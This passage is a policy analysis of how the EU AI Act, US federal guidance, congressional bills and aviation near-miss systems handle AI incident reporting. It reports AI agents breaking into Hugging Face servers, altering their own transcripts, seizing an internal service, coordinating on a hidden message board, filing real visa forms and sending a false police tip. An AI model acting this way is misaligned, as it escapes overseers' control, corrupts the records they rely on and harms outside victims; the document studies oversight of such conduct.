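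Nobody died or fell ill. A platform that hosts AI models might conceivably count as critical infrastructure, but the disruption would also have to be irreversible, and Hugging Face cut off the agents within three days. The incident also fits the property damage criterion poorly, because the agents copied code repositories without destroying them, and a server that its owner can clean and restart is not permanently damaged.

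Fundamental rights offer a more promising basis for treating a break-in as reportable. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so a hack that exposes people's data could lead to an infringement of the laws that protect it. This would make many break-ins reportable even if they did no physical damage, depending on what the intruder reached. No public account establishes that the agents obtained the personal data of people in Europe from Hugging Face.

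The Code avoids the problem by listing serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category. OpenAI signed it, and an attack that ran code on 41 production servers is a serious breach on any ordinary understanding. But a voluntary code cannot add a fifth kind of harm to a statute. The Commission approved the Code as an adequate way to comply with Article 55, so it presumably believes that a serious breach can be a serious incident under the Act. A company that had not signed could dispute this in court, and the text of Article 3(49) would support its argument.

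The case for reporting the wiki and RubyGems incidents is weaker on every ground. Fortune (2026) said only that the Act may require disclosure of the wiki incident. A wiki full of agents' messages deserves a regulator's attention because of what it reveals about the agents, but the definition of a serious incident depends only on the damage.

It is also unclear whether the duty covers harm outside the EU, which matters because Hugging Face is an American company. Article 55 does not expressly limit the duty to harm inside the EU, but the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the break-ins affected any organisations based there.

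### Whether the Act covers models in testing

A company can also argue that the Act did not apply to its model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on models before they are placed on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. In a commentary for Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the Chinese legal writer Zhang Ying reads these provisions together with the definition of a provider and finds a structural gap. If the duties begin only when a model is on the market, a laboratory has none for its most capable unreleased model. The research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack would fall into this gap.

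Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts have yet to agree how the AI Office can use its powers over a model that a company is still testing. The structure of the Act supports him, because the Act regulates goods that a company puts on sale, and a laboratory test can go wrong without the company putting anything on sale.

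The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, later development that builds on the same pre-training run is part of the same model's life. An unreleased research model could therefore count as a version of a product already on sale if the two shared a pre-training run. OpenAI has not said publicly whether this was true of its research model.

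According to MLex (2026), the Commission also argues that using a model internally, including the testing that OpenAI and Anthropic were doing, might itself count as placing it on the market. The Commission plans to decide case by case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, can be quoted for either side. Recital 97 exempts a provider from its duties for purely internal uses that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. It also repeats the exclusion for research before release. Recital 115 describes the duty to report incidents as arising when "the development or use" of a model causes one. The word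 "development" suggests that the duty begins before launch. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but not to override an exemption that the articles state plainly.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside the laboratory to gather data on how it performs for its intended purpose. Read literally, this exception to the exemption does not apply when an agent reaches live servers by accident during a test. OpenAI had planned an offline exercise. Anthropic's PyPI case is somewhat closer to the definition, since the misconfigured test was connected to the real internet from the start, but Anthropic did not intend that either.

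Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, rejects that result. He told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to publish its interpretation, because deciding case by case does not give companies legal certainty. He thinks the Act needs an update if the exemption turns out to be broad.

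Under the current text, the Commission's position is strongest where a commercial model took part and weakest where the model has no link to any product. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ran some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and a company can hardly describe a product it already sells in Europe as a model in pre-market research. A company that has signed the Code would have more difficulty invoking the research exemption, because Commitment 9 covers serious incidents along the entire model lifecycle and invoking the exemption would break that commitment. This gives companies an unwelcome incentive not to sign.

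### From informal contact to formal proceedings

News reports have used "investigation" for several different things the AI Office has done since August. A company faces no legal consequences for failing to respond to informal contact. A request for information is a legal step, and a company can be fined for a misleading answer, but the request is not an accusation of a breach. Formal proceedings can end in a finding that the company broke the law.

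| Date (2026) | Step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August | Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirms that requests have gone to providers of the most advanced models. More than 30 companies received them. | Information requests to the industry |
| 7 September | The Commission says it remains in close contact with OpenAI about the German wiki. | Informal contact |
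| 18 September | Euractiv reports that the AI Office is in contact with OpenAI about RubyGems. | Informal contact |
| October | The AI Office asks OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the summer's break-ins. | Information requests about specific incidents |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. | Planned proceedings, not yet open |

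The August requests covered security, independent external testing, and how companies monitor models after release. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), one security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The October requests followed an informal stage in which OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as already investigating both companies, but it was doing so only in the sense that it was asking them questions.

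As of 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. They also indicated that the Commission might deal with the research exemption by treating the break-ins as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during their internal research.

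Under that approach, it would matter less whether each break-in was a serious incident, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies even if no one was harmed. The dispute about testing would remain, because the companies could reply that the exemption covers risk assessment during research as well as reporting. Lawyers had already raised this objection in October.

### What the AI Office can demand, and whether it can see transcripts

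The Commission exercises its powers over general-purpose models through the AI Office. Under Article 91, it can require providers to hand over the documents the Act obliges them to keep and any additional information needed to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the documents it has received are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. For these evaluations, the Commission can request access to the model through the provider's software interfaces or other technical means, including source code.

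Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office can restrict or recall dangerous models. But Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the office cannot keep a model off the European market and can only impose fines. The text of the Act supports Benifei on what the Commission may ask for. Scannell has a point about what happens if the company refuses, because the remedy is then a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a company that withholds information, supplies incomplete or misleading information, or denies access to a model.

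Recalling a model achieves little if it was never for sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and moved to another. OpenAI had shut down its research model. Pandit would rather regulators spell out the precautions they can impose, such as cutting off internet access until a company has dealt with the safety problem.

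The articles on general-purpose models do not mention transcripts, but the power to demand "any additional information" is broad enough to include them if the AI Office can explain why it needs them. After a break-in, it would have a good reason. METR needed transcripts to work out what the agents at Hugging Face were trying to achieve, and a regulator would need to know the same thing to assess whether OpenAI had understood its model's risks. An initial report under Commitment 9 must also describe the material that shows the model's involvement, so the AI Office should learn from the report which records exist and can then ask for them by name.

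A company can resist either by arguing that transcripts of a model in testing have no bearing on its compliance, which returns to the dispute about the research exemption, or by sending only a selection. It could not refuse simply because the transcripts are confidential, since Article 78 obliges the AI Office to protect trade secrets. The 2026 amendments clarified powers of remote and on-site inspection, but Orrick describes these powers as part of the rules for AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. They would not obviously let an inspector search a developer's servers for records of an unreleased model.

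The AI Office would therefore depend on the company to find the right files, as METR depended on OpenAI in August. METR could check OpenAI's selection against the agents' message board, but the AI Office could not make a similar check if it requested only transcripts. It would also need to request a second record of the same events and an explanation of how the company searched for the files it sent.

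## Federal guidance and bills in the United States

US federal law contains no general duty to report AI incidents, while in the EU companies and regulators disagree about how far the reporting duty reaches. On 16 September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) concluded in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a developer that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to disclose it. They considered an obligation likely only if the behaviour also causes a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or meets an industry-specific reporting rule. In October the White House demanded immediate disclosure, and three agencies published voluntary guidance. As of 30 November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

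### General laws that sometimes apply

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and the likely effect on its business. If a public company had recognised its agents on Monday 20 July, as OpenAI did, and judged the breach material that day, it would have had until Friday 24 July to disclose it.

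The rule is a poor fit for AI incidents because it covers only those that are material to investors. An agent's break-in at another company would have to be very costly before it mattered to investors in Google or Meta, and a false tip to the police would hardly matter to them. The rule may be more relevant to Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, because investors in a newly listed developer might care a great deal about evidence that it cannot control its models.

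All 50 states require companies to notify people, and in some cases regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Merken and Scarcella note that the requirements differ by state and federal statutes add duties only in some industries, such as healthcare and finance. If OpenAI's agents had taken users' personal details from Hugging Face, those users might have been entitled to a notice. But the notice would have been about the data, and the sender might not have known that an AI agent was responsible.

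Another federal rule was still unfinished in the autumn. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act will require operators of critical infrastructure to tell CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, about substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Congress passed the act in 2022, and CISA then missed the deadline for the rule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). By early October CISA had sent the final text to the White House budget office, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The rule would be most useful if an AI agent broke into a power company, because the company would have to report it. An AI developer would have to report only if the rule treated it as critical infrastructure.

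Other federal powers apply after something has gone wrong. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI, for instance by concealing a known weakness. Merken and Scarcella add that the Justice Department could use fraud, securities and computer-crime statutes against a company that recklessly or knowingly let its system break the law. The threat of prosecution may make companies more careful, but also less willing to report incidents voluntarily.

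### The ten practices of October 2026

The most detailed federal document on these incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations, including outside testers, that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) lists the ten practices by stage. The last column of the table pairs each stage with an episode from 2026.

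| Stage | Practices | A relevant episode |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls. 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff. | Anthropic told a model that its test was offline, but the internet connection was open. |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Testing and securing the monitors. | METR and Redwood Research staff found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. |
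| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence. 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity. | OpenAI's agents altered some of their own transcripts. |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before agents resume. | OpenAI rebuilt an internal service on 5–6 July, and its agents attacked Hugging Face five days later. |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties. 9. Notifying government. 10. Sharing information publicly. | OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days after recording the Medicare breach. |

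Many of the preparatory steps address failures from the summer. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to limit agents' network access to an approved list where possible, to confine communication between agents to intended channels, and to look for places where agents could leave messages or copy model weights. The agencies also advise companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently.

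Two of these steps bear directly on reporting. The first is to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses in advance. At OpenAI, a score above an agreed level could have required staff to tell the company's leaders about the agents' message board. But the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each company has to invent its own scale, and a regulator could not easily compare the scores.

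The second step is to create a way for outsiders to report incidents to the company. Outside researchers revealed the German wiki and the RubyGems activity. A staffed address for reports would cost a developer little and might bring in evidence its own searches had missed.

### Keeping evidence and reporting it

Hoefer says a company should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs, analyze the root cause, and write an after-action report on what happened and what should change. It should also strengthen its controls before running the system again.

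In the Hugging Face breach, agents altered some of the transcripts and controlled the system that held the message board, which shows why the logs need protection. If OpenAI had sent a copy of every action to a separate machine that accepted new entries but no edits, METR would have had a record that the agents could not easily change. Such a log would not have helped with the transcripts that OpenAI's first searches missed.

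Johnson also reports that the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and to decide only after staff have told them about the risks. The agencies want companies to have policies on when to take a model or test offline, too. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym run need not stop. Under this guidance, an executive would have had to consider that advice and could have been asked about it afterwards.

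The guidance treats notice to affected parties, to government and to the public as separate practices, so a company can warn a victim before it publishes anything. Hoefer describes channels for companies to send NIST, the NSA and CISA information about incidents and near misses. A single form that all three accepted would help, because federal agencies rarely accept one another's cyber reports.

The agencies have not described the threshold consistently. In a press release of 20 October, NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The joint guidance does not require real-world impacts, and it expressly includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. The difference would have mattered in early July, when OpenAI's agents took administrator control of an internal service. That was a control incident under the guidance,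 but a company relying on the press release could have argued that the takeover had no real-world impact until the agents reached Hugging Face. The guidance is the better authority because all three agencies wrote it.

On 2 November, NIST announced a report, IR 8621, on the workshop it had held in May with more than 400 participants from government, industry, academia and elsewhere. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the agency plans to update the federal guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to do more work on monitoring, evidence and information sharing. It also wants to clarify what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. Those responsibilities were unclear when the UK AI Security Institute had an incident while evaluating another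 organisation's model.

### From a "morally binding" accord to a demand for disclosure

As a first step, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, with commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Each signatory agreed to put strong internal controls in place, have an independent external auditor assess whether they work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

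Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text left open the possibility of later turning the steps into law. They note that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. An auditor might discover an incident that a company had missed or concealed, but would report it to the company's board. The steps described in these accounts do not require the board to tell the government.

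Ten days later, the administration took a much firmer tone. Anthropic had contacted the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had announced on 4 October, about the visa applications, the false murder tip and other incidents. The task force's leaders replied with a public statement, reproduced in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). They said AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and add safeguards. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

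According to the task force's statement, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that the company reported the visa applications on Thursday 8 October. The application submitted in May had apparently gone unnoticed for about four months, and the department heard about it within roughly two weeks of its discovery.

The demand for immediate disclosure cited no statute, did not define an incident and did not name an office to receive reports. Curi and colleagues add that it left enforcement and penalties unclear. A company that ignored it would risk the administration's anger, which may be a strong incentive to comply, but a court could not enforce the demand without a law. The FTC, whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, is among the task force's leaders, offers one possible legal route. If a company publicly promised to maintain effective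 controls and then hid evidence that they had failed, the FTC might treat the promise as deceptive. Because this approach depends on a misleading statement, it would be harder to use against a company that had promised nothing.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build the system through which laboratories report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". It did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

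Hoefer points out that Michael's system is broader than the agencies' guidance. The system covers both attacks by people on AI models and cases where a model itself crosses a boundary. The two kinds of report need different evidence. Investigators of a jailbreak want to know what the attacker typed, while investigators of a control incident want to know why an agent did something nobody asked for. One form could serve both if it included an early question about whether anyone had directed the action.

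By mid-November the task force had also urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from Emergent, which sells software for building apps. This would be a partial safe harbour, in which regulators promise to limit how they use a company's candid report against it. It might encourage reporting, but urging agencies to be lenient is weaker than a legal guarantee. It would also not protect companies from private lawsuits or from state officials such as California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI that month.

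The table shows how each federal step stood in early December 2026.

| Step | Published | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Accord of 29 September | Yes | Voluntary |
| Demand of 9 October for immediate disclosure | Yes | Described by the task force as mandatory, with no statute or penalty named |
| Ten practices of 16 October | Yes | Voluntary |
| Michael's reporting system | No form, definition or deadline is publicly known | None yet |
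| Limits on liability for companies that report | Reported in the press | A recommendation to agencies |

### Bills in Congress

Only Congress could give most of these demands a clear legal basis, and members had proposed reporting laws before the summer's breaches became public. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), which draws on Reuters, describes three groups of reportable incidents:

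- A model attempts to evade human oversight, bypass safeguards or otherwise undermine its operator's control.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights.
- An incident involves a potential chemical, biological, nuclear, cybersecurity or other threat to public safety.

A developer would have seven days after discovering an incident to notify the Department of Commerce. In the most serious cases, the department would then have 48 hours to inform Congress.

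On this description, the bill would require many reports that the state laws do not. California, New York and Illinois require a report of stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured, whereas Moran's bill would require one for the unauthorised access itself. It would also cover attempts. If OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a flaw in RubyGems and failed, the attempt would probably not meet the EU's definition of a serious incident, but it could be reportable to Commerce as a cybersecurity threat.

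OpenAI's responders investigated the agents' use of a message board after the alert of 27 June. If that use counted as bypassing safeguards, the bill would have required OpenAI to report it to Commerce by about 4 July, a week before the agents first got into Hugging Face.

The bill might still not cover the simpler failures at Anthropic. The model that sent the false murder tip is not known to have evaded any control, and the one that submitted real visa forms may have made a poor choice rather than tried to undermine anyone. The federal definition of a control incident fits the visa case better because it includes limits that the operator only implied. Legislators who want such cases reported could borrow that definition.

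Congress would also have to decide how serious an attempt must be to require a report. Covering every attempt in every test could overwhelm the department, while exempting all tests would exclude most of the incidents of 2026. A workable compromise would be to exempt behaviour that stayed within the limits of the test and require a report when an agent went beyond them.

Also in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would likewise require developers to report critical safety incidents to Commerce. PYMNTS reports that Moran thinks a separate reporting bill has a better chance of passing with support from both parties. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, agrees that the narrower scope may help. That seems plausible, since members who disagree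 about liability or state powers could still agree that the government should hear about escaped agents.

Merken and Scarcella describe a Senate proposal for a "duty of care" that would require companies to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary of commerce could seek evidence of a company's precautions even if the company had not decided that an incident was reportable, so this power could complement a reporting law. Neither Moran's bill nor the other proposals had become law by the end of November.

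Commerce is a natural recipient because NIST is part of it. But the White House has asked a defence official to design its own reporting system, and the October guidance offers channels to three agencies. If these arrangements all went ahead, a developer might have to explain the same incident several times while still trying to contain it. Moran's bill would ensure that Congress learned of the worst cases, which is an advantage over the White House's plan, as far as that plan is public.

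### Whether federal law should replace state law

A federal reporting law could leave state laws in place or override them, as happens under pre-emption. Supporters of a national standard argue that it would spare companies from having to meet different requirements in different states and improve transparency across the industry. Critics answer that Congress might remove the states' authority before establishing adequate federal safeguards.

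If Moran's bill displaced the state reporting rules, companies would have to report more kinds of incident, but those in New York and Illinois would have seven days to report instead of the 72 hours due to apply from January 2027. PYMNTS describes no penalty in the bill for failing to report. A federal law without one could leave the country with weaker enforcement than California has now, where the attorney general can seek fines from large developers.

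The argument about duplicate paperwork is weaker for incident reports than for AI regulation in general, because all three state laws already allow officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. If Congress passed a federal reporting duty and the states recognised it, companies would have one main report to write. Pre-emption would matter more to a company that wanted to stop states from requiring anything more, such as the independent audits that Illinois requires.

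### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. Under his proposal, a company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause in development.

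The evaluators could do the most to improve incident reporting, since they might see evidence before a company decided whether an event qualified. Anthropic found its January break-in only while assembling transcripts for METR, which supports this idea. The benefit would depend largely on whether evaluators could contact the government without the company's permission. Otherwise, they would rely on the company's goodwill, as METR did at OpenAI.

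David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain, often by imposing costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. The charge has some basis. Amodei runs one of the leading developers, and the heads of several others had supported his call for a slowdown in September. These companies could probably cope with resident evaluators and long waits more easily than a new company could.

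But the waiting period would also restrain the leading companies, since they are the most likely to have a much stronger model to delay. The objection is also weak when applied to a duty to report incidents, because a short form costs a small developer almost nothing. Congress could limit the more expensive requirements to companies above a revenue threshold, as California does with its fines.

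## How aviation handles near misses and cockpit recordings

By mid-November 2026 the White House task force was urging agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that report critical incidents. US aviation has offered pilots similar protection since 1975 for reporting near misses and small errors. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call the aviation system the gold standard of voluntary reporting, though they doubt that it suits AI. After an aircraft accident, a separate agency takes the cockpit recordings and investigates under different rules.

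### Reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. A similar failure occurred within OpenAI in 2026, when early warnings about its agents' message board did not reach the leaders who could have acted.

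The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It arranged for the reports to go to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else may use the system to report an actual or potential safety problem. Filing is voluntary and does not replace reports that other rules require.

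A strip at the top of each form holds the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen every report within five working days and may phone the reporter for clarification. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. The analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, and NASA later destroys the original report. As of April 2021, the FAA knew of no breach of confidentiality in the system under NASA's management.

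The reporter gets two protections. Federal regulations forbid the FAA to use a report, or anything derived from it, to take enforcement action. But the FAA may learn of the same error from someone else. If a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and a controller notices, the FAA can open a case and find that the pilot broke the rules. It will still not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

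- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence or qualification.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

The protections do not cover accidents or crimes. NASA leaves the names in when it passes reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA.

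NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years. By April 2026 it generally received more than 10,000 a month, and the total had passed 2.3 million. Under 20% of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules* page, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says that NASA does not verify the claims in them. The database can therefore show that pilots keep describing the same problem, but it cannot prove what happened on a particular flight.

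When a report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert, with identities removed, to whoever can fix it. It sends alert bulletins for urgent hazards and "for your information" notices for others, and discusses some of both in a monthly call with the FAA. It had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order recipients to act on the alerts, but they often do. In 2023, after a notice about two charts that gave different directions for the same holding pattern, an FAA office replied that it would have the charts corrected. After another notice, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and move a marking that pilots could misread in bad weather.

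### Who may hear a cockpit recording

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and, like NASA, does not regulate airlines. One of its main sources is the cockpit voice recorder, which picks up the crew's voices, radio calls, and sounds such as engine noise and alarms. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigations* (2019) tells the investigator in charge to have the recorder switched off as soon as possible, because it may record over the accident if left running. Nobody may play the recording at the scene or on the airline's premises. The investigator ships the recorder to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington, where a specialist copies the entire recording, without filters, before anyone listens.

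Companies take part in the investigation because the NTSB needs their technical knowledge. Their representatives must sign a statement that participants may not withhold relevant information. A company cannot send a lawyer or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The table shows who has access to the recording and the transcript.

| Who | Audio | Transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder specialist, investigator in charge and two NTSB directors | Automatic access | Access as needed for the investigation |
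| Recorder group: the NTSB and FAA, usually with the manufacturer, airline and pilots' union | Only together, in the listening room | They write it, but take away no copy or notes |
| The crew of the flight | May listen under supervision | May comment, but not change it |
| Other NTSB staff | With approval | With approval |
| The public | None | The parts the NTSB considers relevant |

The group that transcribes the recording writes down words and sounds without interpreting them. NTSB directors decide afterwards which remarks matter, and may delete irrelevant conversation as long as they mark the cut. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the NTSB to publish the relevant parts of the transcript at its public hearing or, if it holds none, when most of the other factual reports go into the public file. The law also forbids the NTSB to release the audio.

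In May 2026, Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the ban protects privacy, the integrity of investigations, and respect for victims and their families. Congress added the rule in 1982 and restated it in 1990, according to the notes to the statute. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) traces the law to the 1988 crash of Delta flight 1141. The release of that flight's recording, in which the crew joked about flight attendants shortly before take-off, embarrassed the pilots and the airline. Given the dates, the crash could explain only the 1990 version.

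The ban failed in May 2026, when people used AI tools to turn images from an NTSB public file back into approximate audio. The images showed the frequencies of a ringing sound in the cockpit, which NTSB staff had tried to identify while investigating the crash of UPS flight 2976 in Louisville. One man who said he knew nothing about audio needed about ten minutes to convert them. The NTSB temporarily closed its public files on all investigations, and 41 were still under review when Michigan Public reported the story on 30 May.

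Under the U.S. Code, a party to a lawsuit can sometimes obtain the recording. A judge must first listen to it in private and be persuaded that the available transcript is not enough for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary. The judge must then limit its use to that case and keep it from anyone who does not need it. If the recording becomes evidence, the court seals it. The NTSB's accident report has stronger protection, because nobody may use any part of it in a civil lawsuit for damages over the accident.

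### The international rule

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets standards for accident investigations worldwide. Its current edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, replaced earlier ones on 28 November 2024.

Standard 5.12 of the annex protects investigation records. An ICAO text from before a 2016 revision lists witness statements, medical information, cockpit recordings and their transcripts among the protected records. A state could release them for purposes other than investigation only if its judicial authorities decided that the benefit of disclosure outweighed the harm to the current investigation and future ones. The ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016), written for the revised rule, calls this weighing of public interests a balancing test and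 has each state designate an authority to carry it out. The rule responds to a fear that witnesses will stop talking to investigators if they expect a prosecutor to read their statements.

Many countries have not put this protection into law. ICAO audits whether states' legislation keeps cockpit recordings from the public and from unrelated uses. Worldwide implementation was 48.91% in October 2020, according to training slides on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site.

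Annex 13 also treats near misses more seriously than the AI laws do. ICAO defines a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident, and notes that accidents and serious incidents differ "only in the result". The airliner's near miss with the mountain in 1974 would fit this definition. The EU AI Act uses "serious incident" for events that have already led to harm, so an AI agent nearly shutting down a hospital would not count as one.

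### Whether protection increases reporting or safety

The growth from 400 reports a month to more than 10,000 is the most obvious evidence for protection, but it is only a correlation. Reporting also became easier. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a filing from September 2025, estimates that NASA will receive about 126,000 aviation reports a year and that airlines will forward 107,100 of them electronically from their own reporting systems. The number of reports also depends on the amount of flying. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, even though pilots' protection had not changed.

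A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. In the Air Charter Safety Foundation's separate voluntary programme, which has 292 participating members, monthly reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests seasonal effects and safer flying as causes, but says people may also have reported a smaller share of events.

NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for railways on the same model, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies had joined as of 2022. Some later left because they thought it ineffective. A rail worker's protection depends on an agreement between the employer and the regulator, whereas a pilot can report whether or not the airline approves. The railway system shows that offering protection doesn't guarantee participation, though the two industries differ in too many ways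 for the comparison to measure the effect of protection.

Wei and Heim also cite research across several industries finding that fear of identification and reprisal is a main reason people do not report, and that this fear persists even in anonymous systems. The research supports protecting people who report as a way to get more reports, but it doesn't show how many more. In its filing, NASA predicts a "significant loss of safety data" if the protections ended. NASA also describes overwhelming support for the system in the 640 public comments it received, but people who value a programme are the most likely to write in about it.

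The evidence that reporting improves safety is weaker. NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents its system has prevented is "unknowable". The corrected charts and repainted markings are better evidence than the volume of reports because each can be traced to a report, but nobody knows whether any of them prevented a crash.

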